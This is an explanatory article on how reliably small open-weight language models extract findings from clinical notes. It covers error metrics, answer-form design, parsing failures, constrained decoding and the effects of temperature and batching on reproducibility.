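# How reliable small open-weight language models are at extracting findings from clinical notes

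## Small language models and the task of reading clinical notes

Clinical information extraction is the conversion of free text in a medical record into structured entries such as symptoms, diagnoses, test results and medications. Clinicians record much of what they learn about a patient as prose, but disease registries, audits and research databases need that information in tables. Traditionally, someone reads each chart and fills in a form. A language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, can do the same job from written instructions. Some language models are now small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, so the records stay on site. The reliability of the resulting lists depends on which findings a model leaves out and which it adds without support.

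### One note and its findings

The following note is invented.

> 58-year-old man, three days of cough and fever, short of breath on the stairs since yesterday. Denies chest pain. Type 2 diabetes and hypertension, takes metformin and lisinopril. Father died of lung cancer. Crackles at right base. Chest X-ray: right lower lobe consolidation. Started amoxicillin.

Suppose a hospital wants to extract the same twenty items from every note of this kind. This note doesn't mention seven of them, such as stroke and warfarin. The other thirteen should be extracted as follows.

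| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Cough; fever; shortness of breath | present |
| Crackles; consolidation on X-ray | present |
| Type 2 diabetes; hypertension | present |
| Metformin; lisinopril; amoxicillin | present |
| Chest pain | denied |
| Lung cancer | family history only (father) |
| Penicillin allergy | not documented |

The last three rows are the difficult ones. A plain keyword search would match "chest pain" and "lung cancer" and attribute both to the patient. In the allergy row, "not documented" does not mean "no allergy", because the doctor may have asked and written nothing down, or nobody may have asked. That distinction matters for a man who has just started amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin.

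### Counting the errors

The ten items marked "present" are the true findings in this note. Suppose a model reports eight findings, seven of them correct. It has missed three true findings (shortness of breath, lisinopril and crackles), which count as omissions. Its eighth finding is lung cancer, which counts as an invented finding, or fabrication, because the note does not support it for this patient, even though the words "lung cancer" appear in the text.

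Precision is the share of reported findings that are in the note, here 7/8 or 87.5%. Recall, often called sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of true findings that the model reports, here 7/10 or 70%. Which matters more depends on the use. In *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on mental health notes, Saha and Edgcomb (2026) put recall first in suicide-risk screening, where a missed case may delay help. They allow for a higher precision threshold in less acute screening, where false alarms wear out the staff.

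F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.875 × 0.70 / 1.575 ≈ 0.78

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. A model that reported a single correct finding from this note would have 100% precision and 10% recall. Their ordinary average is 55%, but the F1 is only 0.18. F1 doesn't show whether a model mostly misses findings or reports false ones. A model with 70% precision and 87.5% recall also scores 0.78, but it would be very different to work with because most of its errors would be false findings.

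Specificity is the share of absent findings that the model does not report. Ten of the hospital's twenty items are absent in this patient and the model wrongly reported one, so specificity is 9/10. This number depends heavily on the length of the form. With a hundred items, ninety of them absent, the same mistake gives 89/90, or about 99%. If the model is instead asked to list everything in the note, there is no fixed set of absent findings to count, so specificity has no clear meaning.

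All four measures presuppose reference labels, the human-made list of what each note contains.

### What the model does with the note

A language model processes text as tokens, which are strings of characters such as a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. At temperature zero, it always selects the most probable token. The model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine this computation, and training adjusts them.

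The prompt is the text the user supplies, in this case the instructions, the list of items and the note. It may include few-shot examples, which are notes paired with their correct findings. A prompt without examples is called "zero-shot". Before release, a model usually goes through instruction tuning, in which developers train it on requests paired with suitable responses so that it carries out a request instead of just continuing the text. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the user's own task. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's parameters, and it takes many more labelled notes than a prompt could hold.

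### From rules to prompts

The oldest extraction systems use rules made of word lists and patterns, such as "denies" shortly before a symptom's name. In 2001, Wendy Chapman and colleagues published a simple algorithm of this type for identifying negated findings in discharge summaries. Rules need little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they fail when a department changes its phrasing.

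Trained encoder models followed, mostly based on BERT, a 2018 model. An encoder turns a passage into numbers rather than writing text, and a further layer uses those numbers to assign labels, for instance marking each word as "medication" or "dosage". Someone with clinical knowledge has to label training examples for every new task. Versions trained on medical text, such as ClinicalBERT and PubMedBERT, became standard tools, although in several applications researchers saw little or no gain over much simpler statistical methods.

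In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) showed that a general model could extract information from clinical notes given instructions and a single example. They used instruction-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, a closed model family whose largest published member has 175 billion parameters, at temperature zero. The texts were 105 real, de-identified snippets from hospitals affiliated with the University of Minnesota, and two authors with backgrounds in both medicine and language processing made the reference labels. When listing medications, GPT-3 reached a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.83 with no example, and 0.90 and 0.92 with one. The baseline, a software library called ScispaCy, had a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.67. Adding the example also made GPT-3's output tidier, which reduced the clean-up code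 from 32 lines to eight.

In the same paper, when the prompt asked for discontinued medications and the note contained only active ones, GPT-3 usually invented a finding by listing an active medication as discontinued. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this by asking for all medications and their status together.

The other obstacle was that GPT-3 ran only on OpenAI's servers, and the data use agreements of most research collections forbade sending notes there. The team worked around this for one task, expanding abbreviations. They trained the far smaller PubMedBERT on GPT-3's answers for public snippets, then ran it on restricted intensive-care notes, where it chose the right expansion 78% of the time. They called experiments with locally run models an important next step, and small open-weight models later made that step practical for hospitals.

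### What counts as small, and what fits in memory

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), a survey, reports that early studies defined small models as those with 1 to 20 billion parameters, while later work preferred to define them as 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models of the day. For a clinic, the practical limit is memory. One or a few ordinary graphics cards, or a good laptop, can hold models in the range of roughly 1 to 24 billion parameters.

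An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open source more strictly, requiring the training data and code as well. The weights are enough to run an extraction, but without the training data, an outsider cannot rule out that the model was trained on a publicly available set of test notes.

The memory requirement follows from simple arithmetic. At 16 bits each parameter takes two bytes, so 4 billion parameters take 8 GB and 8 billion take 16 GB. Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer bits, typically at a small cost in accuracy. At 4 bits the same models take 2 GB and 4 GB. Real use needs somewhat more:

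| Model size | 16 bits, with a fifth added for overhead | 4 bits, with the same overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 9.6 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 8 billion parameters | 19.2 GB | 4.8 GB |

The upper row agrees with the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, a table for an earlier generation of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The text also takes up memory. For the 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the Virginia table adds 0.4 GB for a context of 4,000 tokens and 2.9 GB for 32,000, which is more than the model itself uses. A machine that handles single notes can therefore run out of memory on a long chart preceded by several worked examples.

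Model names are an unreliable guide to memory use. Gemma 4 E4B has 4 billion "effective" parameters, but Google lists it at 17.9 GB in 16 bits and 4.5 GB in 4 bits, close to an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, because it has large lookup tables that the name leaves out. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for any one token, which makes it fast. However, all 26 billion must be held in memory, which takes 14.4 GB at 4 bits.

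### Why hospitals run models themselves

Privacy law is usually the first reason for processing clinical notes locally. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers patient records in general, and a separate federal rule (42 CFR Part 2) protects records of substance use treatment. Saha and Edgcomb cite that rule as one reason for keeping behavioural health notes away from outside services. Such restrictions can also affect research. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) makes no comparison with commercial models because the reports could not be sent to a third party's servers.

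Running a model locally does not by itself make patient data secure. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) makes this point in presenting an isolated installation for hospital use. A local machine with an open network port and patient names in its logs is no more secure than a well-run service contracted from an outside provider.

A local model has no per-query fee, though someone has to buy and maintain the machine. It also stays the same until its owner replaces it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted mentions of the fifty most-used models in biomedical abstracts. In 42% of cases, the vendor had already retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. Downloaded weights have no retirement date, yet open-weight models made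 up only 12.2% of the mentions. A downloaded model also works without an internet connection, which may be reason enough for a rural clinic to choose one.

The term "resource-limited" covers a wide range of conditions, even in hardware alone. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, used no graphics card. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, an emergency department study from April 2026, chose models to fit a laptop with a 12 GB graphics card. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, from July 2026, also describes its computing as constrained, but it used a workstation with a 48 GB professional card that many clinics could not afford.

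Projects can also lack trained annotators, clinicians' time or research in their own language. Trained people have to produce the reference labels, and the Great Ormond Street team labelled 400 of its 2,111 reports by hand. Clinicians' time is scarcer still, and that project limited its clinical oversight to three meetings. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a Swiss study of September 2026, used French notes because earlier evaluations had paid too little attention to languages other than English. These shortages don't always accompany a lack of hardware, since a well-equipped hospital may work in a language that has been little studied and a clinic with one old laptop may have excellent annotators.

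### The models of late 2026 and the models in the studies

Google released Gemma 4 E2B and E4B in April 2026 and a 12-billion-parameter version in June. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the 12-billion version as suited to laptops with at least 16 GB of memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 sizes include 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Mistral's Ministral 3 sizes include 8 and 14 billion. The newest model is Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released in early December 2026. It has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and a licence that permits commercial use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Its total parameter count puts it outside the small range, but at 4 bits per parameter its weights take up about 17.5 GB, which can fit on a single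 24 GB graphics card.

Clinical studies mostly concern older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model a study names to the study's publication. The mean lag rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median lag was three months for preprints and 21 months for randomised trials. These figures cover medical research on language models of every size and purpose, so they only roughly indicate the lag for studies of small models and extraction.

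The individual extraction studies fit the pattern. The emergency department team chose its candidate models in December 2024 and January 2025 and published in April 2026. The brain MRI study used Llama 3.1, from July 2024. The Swiss hospital tested models of 8 to 24 billion parameters from the Mistral, Phi4, Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Meditron3 families. Saha and Edgcomb demonstrated their method in September 2026 with two Llama models from late 2024. Newer small models appear in medical tests, but on related tasks. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 on questions about long medical dialogues, and *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) tested Gemma 4 on judging biomedical claims.

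This year's models will probably do better, on average, than older ones did. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a multicentre study of October 2026, found that later groups of models generally scored higher than earlier ones. But scores varied widely within each group, and the study advises against taking a recent release date as a sign of clinical performance. A clinic that installs Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5 today still has to test the model on its own notes.

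## Defining the findings and the form of the answer

Before a clinic can test a model on its notes, someone has to design the form the model will fill in. The designer chooses which values each item can take and whether a diagnosis counts when the note implies it without naming it. The designer also chooses whether the model works through a fixed checklist or writes its own list, and software has to be able to read the result. Any of these choices can change the measured error rate, even with the same model.

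### Two values or three

The simplest form of answer has two values, present and absent. For the 58-year-old man with a cough, chest pain, which he denied, and penicillin allergy, which his note never mentions, would both be marked absent. This is harmless when counting patients with diabetes, but an audit of allergy checks needs to distinguish an allergy the patient denied from one the note doesn't mention.

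A three-value form (yes, no, not documented) separates findings recorded as absent from findings not mentioned in the note, so later rules can treat them differently. It also allows a new error, in which the model answers "no" for a finding that isn't mentioned. A score that counts only "yes" answers won't show these invented denials.

In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) tested how consistently models apply the third value, "not documented". The notes were de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research collection from one US hospital. For each note, the models filled in 17 yes/no/not documented flags, such as acute kidney injury, living alone and a palliative care consultation. They also chose reasons for admission from 47 tags and marked one as dominant. Murin wrote three prompts for this form: a prose description, a version that asked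 for quotations from the note before the answers, and a questionnaire. The two models, GPT-5.4-nano and the larger GPT-5.4, are proprietary OpenAI products that a clinic cannot download. Both ran at temperature zero. Nobody labelled the notes by hand, so the results show how much the answers depend on the prompt's wording and the model, but not which answers were right.

Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

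κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two prompts each produce "yes" on 10 of 100 notes and "no" on the other 90, but only five of the "yes" notes are the same. The answers match on 90 notes, so observed agreement is 0.90. Random answers in the same proportions would match on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the notes on average. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

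On 1,500 notes that both models processed, the median kappa between prompts was as follows.

| Flag values | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, not documented | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| "No" and "not documented" merged | 0.81 | 0.91 |

In a larger pool of 6,500 notes, the prompts produced 24,523 disagreements on the flags. Of these, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" with "not documented" left 7,688 disagreements. Murin acknowledges that some of this drop is automatic, because coarser categories leave less room to disagree. Still, most of the disagreements were about how to record a finding's absence rather than whether the finding was present.

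Changing the model affected the answers more than rewording the prompt did. Given the same prompt, the two models agreed with a median kappa of 0.32 to 0.43 on the three-value flags, and about 0.7 after merging. They chose different dominant admission tags on almost half the notes, whereas rewording the prompt for GPT-5.4 changed that tag on about one note in eight. The smaller model also put 44% of its tags in catch-all categories such as "other", against 26% for the larger one, and answers differed most between prompts in these categories.

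A clinic can repeat this check on an open-weight model without labelled notes by running two wordings of the prompt on the same notes and comparing the answers item by item. If the disagreements are mainly between "no" and "not documented", Murin suggests merging the two values or asking about documentation in a separate field. An item with high agreement can still be inaccurate, since both wordings can lead to the same mistake.

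Three values may also be too few. The man's father had lung cancer, and none of the three describes that properly. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) has further tags, including "history of" and "suspected". Annotators may use "suspected" only when the writer of the note suspects the condition, never for their own doubts. But finer categories are harder to fill in. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) used published Japanese case reports annotated with 113 categories, some of which separate the patient's findings from other people's. Its fine-tuned Med42-70B, far larger than a small model, had a recall of 0.92 for the patient's own conditions and 0.41 for those that were not the patient's.

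### Whether an inferred diagnosis is an invented one

The man's note does not contain the word "pneumonia", but it records fever, crackles, a consolidation on the X-ray and a new antibiotic, and almost any doctor would infer pneumonia from these. Suppose the form includes pneumonia, and the model that earlier reported eight findings, seven of them correct, now reports pneumonia as a ninth. If only stated findings count, pneumonia is a second invented finding and precision falls from 88% (7/8) to 78% (7/9). If reasonable inferences also count, pneumonia is correct and precision is 89% (8/9).

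The dispute over this has centred on SOAP notes, a standard format that records the patient's account (subjective), the examination findings (objective), the assessment and the plan. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that writing such a note involves clinical inference, which evaluators should not call hallucination. They work for Augnito, which sells documentation software. They had an unnamed language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised doctor–patient conversations, and a model also judged each claim in the notes. When the judge accepted only claims stated explicitly in the conversation, the mean rate of hallucinated claims was 35.2%. When it also accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The second standard accepts a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease,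 for example, in a conversation where the patient describes burning stomach pain and daily ibuprofen use but the doctor never names the disease.

The gap between 35.2% and 9.1% overstates how much depends on inference. Some of the claims that failed the first standard were plain synonyms, such as "emesis" for vomiting, or lisinopril for the brand name Zestril. The second judge could also look up terms in medical reference sources. But the broader standard accepts claims that would be false in an extracted table, such as a plan to consider referral to a gastroenterologist when the doctor in the conversation never mentioned one. The paper's sample note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history, which reads like a paraphrase but assumes a pack a day, when the patient reported fifteen years of smoking and no daily amount.

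Other researchers allow much less inference beyond the text. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts as an error any additional diagnosis that would need further testing to support it, such as "possible underlying COPD" in a pneumonia patient. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, give a practical reason for such caution. They had a model add to real intensive-care records a hedged diagnosis that the originals did not contain. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, slightly above the small range, then summarised each record. The added diagnosis reappeared in 25% of summaries when it commonly accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16% when it does not, almost always as a possibility. However, a clinician who reviewed 24 of these additions found only 14 truly unsupported and considered the others defensible, although all were meant to be inventions.

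In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited notes from three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. In one experiment, they had the same model review the same 1,295 suspected errors under two different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of the errors when told to reject any for which it could defend the note, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. They conclude that an error rate can be interpreted only alongside the instructions that produced it.

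The designer of a form has to choose whether to allow inferred findings, and that choice changes what counts as a missed finding. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency department diagnoses, the input text named only 43% of the diagnoses that the evidence supported. General models without task-specific training found 37–65% of the named diagnoses but only 9–31% of the rest. A Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, trained for the task, found 74% of the named diagnoses and 56% of the rest. The benchmark identified named diagnoses by matching words, so some that it counted as unnamed may have appeared in the text as abbreviations. Even so, a clinic that includes inferred diagnoses in its reference labels can expect a small model without task-specific training to miss many of them.

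For most registries and audits, the literal rule is the safer default because a second person can check each answer against the text. If inferred diagnoses are useful, as they may be in screening, the form can include a separate value for them, such as "implied". The man's pneumonia then appears in the table, marked as inferred rather than written by his doctor.

### An open list or a fixed checklist

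With a fixed checklist, the scorer compares the model's answer for each item with the human one. The scorer can then calculate recall, precision, F1 and specificity, and can see when the model skipped an item. However, the model can't report findings that the checklist leaves out. If the checklist has no item for coughing up blood, the model's omission of it doesn't lower recall, because the reference labels omit it too.

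An open list can include unexpected findings, but the scorer first has to match the model's entries to those on the human list. Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, did this for doctors' orders in transcripts of simulated consultations. Medically trained annotators had found 255 orders in 100 transcripts. The open-weight models had 3.8 or 8 billion parameters and ran at temperature zero. The researchers paired orders by the words their descriptions shared and calculated an F1 from the pairs, counting unpaired orders as omissions or inventions. They scored the wording of the descriptions separately. The best open-weight model was MediPhi-Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter medical model, which scored 66.3% on pairing and 51.9% on wording with two examples in the prompt. Some apparent omissions occurred because models had merged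 several lab tests into one order.

The rule for pairing a model's findings with the annotators' can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Han and colleagues scored every result under two rules. The exact rule required identical text, and the relaxed rule also accepted a match when one text contained the other, provided the category was the same. Without examples or fine-tuning, Gemma-3-27B had an F1 of 0.319 under the relaxed rule and 0.167 under the exact rule. After fine-tuning, the scores were closer, at 0.907 and 0.871, because the model had learned where the annotators started and ended each finding.

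Scoring whole lists is stricter still. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset built from real discharge summaries, human annotators agreed on 90.4% of individual items in the past medical history but on only 56% of complete lists. If each item had an independent 90.4% chance of agreement, a list of six items would match completely about 55% of the time. A model with the same accuracy would look good or poor depending on whether its developers published the item figure or the list figure.

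### File formats and unreadable answers

A program has to parse the model's answer, or turn its text into entries in a table. In JSON, the most common format for this, each item is a name and a value, such as `"chest_pain": "no"`. XML puts each value between tags, and YAML relies on line breaks and indentation. A single missing quotation mark can make the whole answer unreadable to the program.

*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) compared the three formats on 105 real, de-identified hospital notes, using seven open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with greedy decoding. An open prompt asked for any medically relevant information, while targeted prompts asked only for medications, symptoms or demographics. The table gives the percentage of answers that a standard parser could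 read, first for the open prompt and then for the targeted prompts.

| Model | JSON | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8 → 94.4 | 41.1 → 81.6 | 29.9 → 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 83.2 → 99.4 | 43.0 → 94.7 | 52.3 → 83.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.3 → 97.2 | 39.3 → 94.4 | 29.0 → 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8 → 97.8 | 54.2 → 96.9 | 23.4 → 92.2 |
| Mistral-8B | 81.3 → 96.0 | 57.9 → 89.1 | 47.7 → 80.4 |
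| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 → 100 | 61.7 → 98.4 | 44.9 → 97.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.1 → 99.4 | 43.0 → 97.2 | 47.7 → 97.5 |

JSON was the safest output format for every model, and narrowing the request helped more than using a larger model. Many answers failed because models left out the quotation marks around a blood pressure such as 128/68, did not escape special characters or produced malformed lists. Other models repeated the same text endlessly and never finished the answer. The researchers did not check whether the readable answers were correct.

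Examples in the prompt also help. The open-weight models that Corbeil and colleagues tested had parsing problems in 10–20% of answers without examples and in 1–4% with them. The models had to give the transcript line numbers that each order came from, and one recurring fault was a run-on list of these numbers.

Recall depends heavily on how the software handles answers it cannot parse. Suppose a model processes 100 notes with ten findings each and extracts 90% of the findings whenever its answer parses. If 15 answers fail to parse and the software stores an empty list for each, true recall is 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%. An evaluation that excludes those 15 notes will still give 90%. Murin excluded records that failed validation, which is reasonable for measuring agreement but would inflate a measure of accuracy. Han and colleagues counted unrecoverable answers as empty, so those failures lowered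 their reported recall.

In routine use, there are no reference labels to show which answers failed. An empty list from a failed answer looks the same as one from a healthy patient, and a form that allows only "present" or "absent" will record every finding as absent. These misses are unlikely to be spread evenly across patients. Neveditsin and colleagues found more failures in longer notes and in physicians' notes, many of them dense with laboratory values, so the patients with the most findings may be the most likely to have them missed. The software should therefore store "failed" as a separate status and count how often it occurs. Running the same prompt again at temperature zero will usually reproduce the failure, so the note needs either a different prompt or a person to read it.

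An answer can also be readable but incomplete, because every model has a limit on output length and some software repairs a cut-off list by closing the brackets. When Han and colleagues capped their fine-tuned models' output at 900 tokens, about a fifth of the test sentences hit the cap, and those sentences held about half of all the findings. For models of 13 billion parameters or more, recall was 0.57–0.59 on the capped sentences and 0.91–0.94 on the others. The capped sentences were also more crowded and probably harder, but raising the limit improved F1 for all nine models.

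### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents badly formed answers by blocking, at each step, any token that could not lead to a valid answer. After `"chest_pain":`, for example, it can allow only "yes", "no" or "not_documented". At temperature zero, the model takes the most probable token that remains. The method prevents missing quotation marks and misspelt values, but an answer can still hit the length limit.

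Very small or heavily compressed models may depend on constrained decoding. In *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, locally run quantised models produced no valid JSON from prompting alone. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 non-clinical tasks with greedy decoding. Without constraints, 79–100% of answers fitted the required form, and with constraints all did. Some answers were still wrong. On one task that required two actions, the smallest model gave only one, which the form permitted. A list of clinical findings could leave one out and still be valid in the same way.

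Studies disagree on whether the constraint itself makes answers worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that it can. On synthetic puzzles, the constraint raised the share of valid answers from models below 3 billion parameters from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. On a calendar task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model always produced valid answers, but the constraint cut the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became 180 minutes. *Constrained Decoding* (2026), however, reports that constrained answers are consistently better when the prompt and the expected format stay the same.

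In the closest clinical evidence, the zero-shot tests by Han and colleagues, enforcing a JSON form had little effect on seven of the nine models, changing F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008. The other two models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the constraint blocked it. The F1 of one of them, LLM-jp-4-32B, fell from 0.150 to zero. When the researchers let it reason freely and constrained only the final answer, its F1 reached 0.172, with some extra output length. A form can also include reasoning, as in the clinical classification tests in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026), which used a constrained form with a short free-text reason alongside the label.

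A clinic that uses constrained decoding has to choose the permitted values carefully, because the model cannot output anything else. If the form allows only "yes" and "no" for penicillin allergy, the model must choose one even when the patient's note doesn't mention allergies.

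## Setting the temperature to zero: what it fixes and what it does not

If a note doesn't mention penicillin allergy but the model must answer "yes" or "no", it may score the two answers almost equally. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses between them. At temperature zero, the same note should produce the same table every time. This makes the extraction easier to audit and debug, but it has much less effect on how many answers are right.

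### From scores to an answer

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all tokens the model could choose. Dividing by a small T enlarges the differences between scores, which gives the highest-scoring token more of the probability. Suppose "yes" scores 2.0, "no" scores 1.9, and constrained decoding blocks all other tokens.

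| Temperature | Chance of "yes" | Chance of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.7 | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | always | never |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the formula and picks the option with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The scores are still 2.0 and 1.9. Another patient's note might say "allergic to penicillin" and produce scores of 9 and 1, but the table would show "yes" for both patients. Some software can return the underlying probabilities, which a clinic can use to flag doubtful answers.

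A low temperature above zero still leaves some randomness. At 0.1, the second answer in this example comes up about one time in four. Even small chances of a different answer add up over a long form. If the top answer has a 98% chance on each of twenty items, the model gives the top answer to all twenty in only 67% of runs. A fixed random seed makes the software repeat the same draws, but the answers still depend on an arbitrary choice of seed.

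Some commercial models cannot be set to a temperature of zero. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, a June 2026 study of lung disease notes, used 0.0 for seven commercial models, but OpenAI had fixed the temperature of its reasoning models o1, o1-mini and o3-mini at 1.0. A clinic that runs a downloaded model controls the temperature itself, but it should set zero explicitly because many programs default to a higher value.

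Setting the temperature to zero helps most while people are still developing the extraction. If someone rewrites the prompt and an answer changes, the new wording is the likely cause, whereas at a temperature of 0.7 the answer might have changed even with the old prompt.

### Why identical requests can still differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of addition, and a model performs billions of additions for each token.

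*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that answers vary mainly because servers process requests together in batches of different sizes. To keep the whole graphics card busy, the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. A user can't see how many other requests are in the batch, so the differences look random. Batch size causes the same problem on servers that run on ordinary processors. The common explanation that a graphics card's many processors finish in an unpredictable order is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics card gave exactly the same result each time.

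To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. The model returned 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the model continues each from different text, so further differences follow.

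Such a switch needs a near-tie between the two highest-scoring tokens, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran encyclopaedia text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, both alone and in a batch of 32. The most probable next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and at all of them the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing.

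The number format also matters. In a further test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching changed the top token at 320 positions in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps few digits, and at 45 in float16, which keeps more. It changed none in 32-bit format, but that format doubles the memory the model needs. In bfloat16, the gap between the top two scores sometimes changed by more than 0.3, easily enough to reverse the order of the 2.0 and 1.9 scores in the penicillin example.

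Extraction should suffer less from this than open-ended writing, because most tokens in a completed checklist are item names and punctuation, which the model predicts with near certainty. If each token instead had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, about a third of 200-token answers would contain at least one change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how batching shifts token probabilities in four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each on a single card. The shifts were substantial for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. The tokens most likely to change in a checklist are therefore mainly the values of items the model is unsure about.

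### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab developed a fix that keeps the order of addition the same whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The fix makes the model slower. On one graphics card, Qwen3-8B produced 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens in 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

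Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a free program for serving models, added the method as a start-up option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that in one test of 50 trials on Qwen3-8B with varying batches, the model produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one with the option on. The option slowed inference by an average of 34% in the two faster of three configurations. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At release it did not cover mixture-of-experts models, so a clinic that runs one, such as Gemma 4 26B A4B, needs to check whether its version of SGLang supports them.

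A clinic can also avoid batches altogether by sending one note at a time. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that four requests on a single consumer graphics card took 8.3 seconds together and 21.9 seconds one after another. Sending them separately was 2.6 times slower, a greater slowdown than with either fix, but it requires no special software. At that pace, a thousand requests take about an hour and a half, which is acceptable for a registry that updates overnight.

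### Repeated runs on clinical tasks

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two open-weight models that a hospital could run itself, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, both quantised to four bits. Before the main experiment, they checked whether their machine gave repeatable answers. They wrote three clinical prompts, which asked for a treatment choice, the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, and a single laboratory value from a note. They ran each prompt on each model at temperature zero, twenty times with a fixed seed and twenty times without. When requests ran one at a time, all twenty answers were identical for each of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and seed setting.

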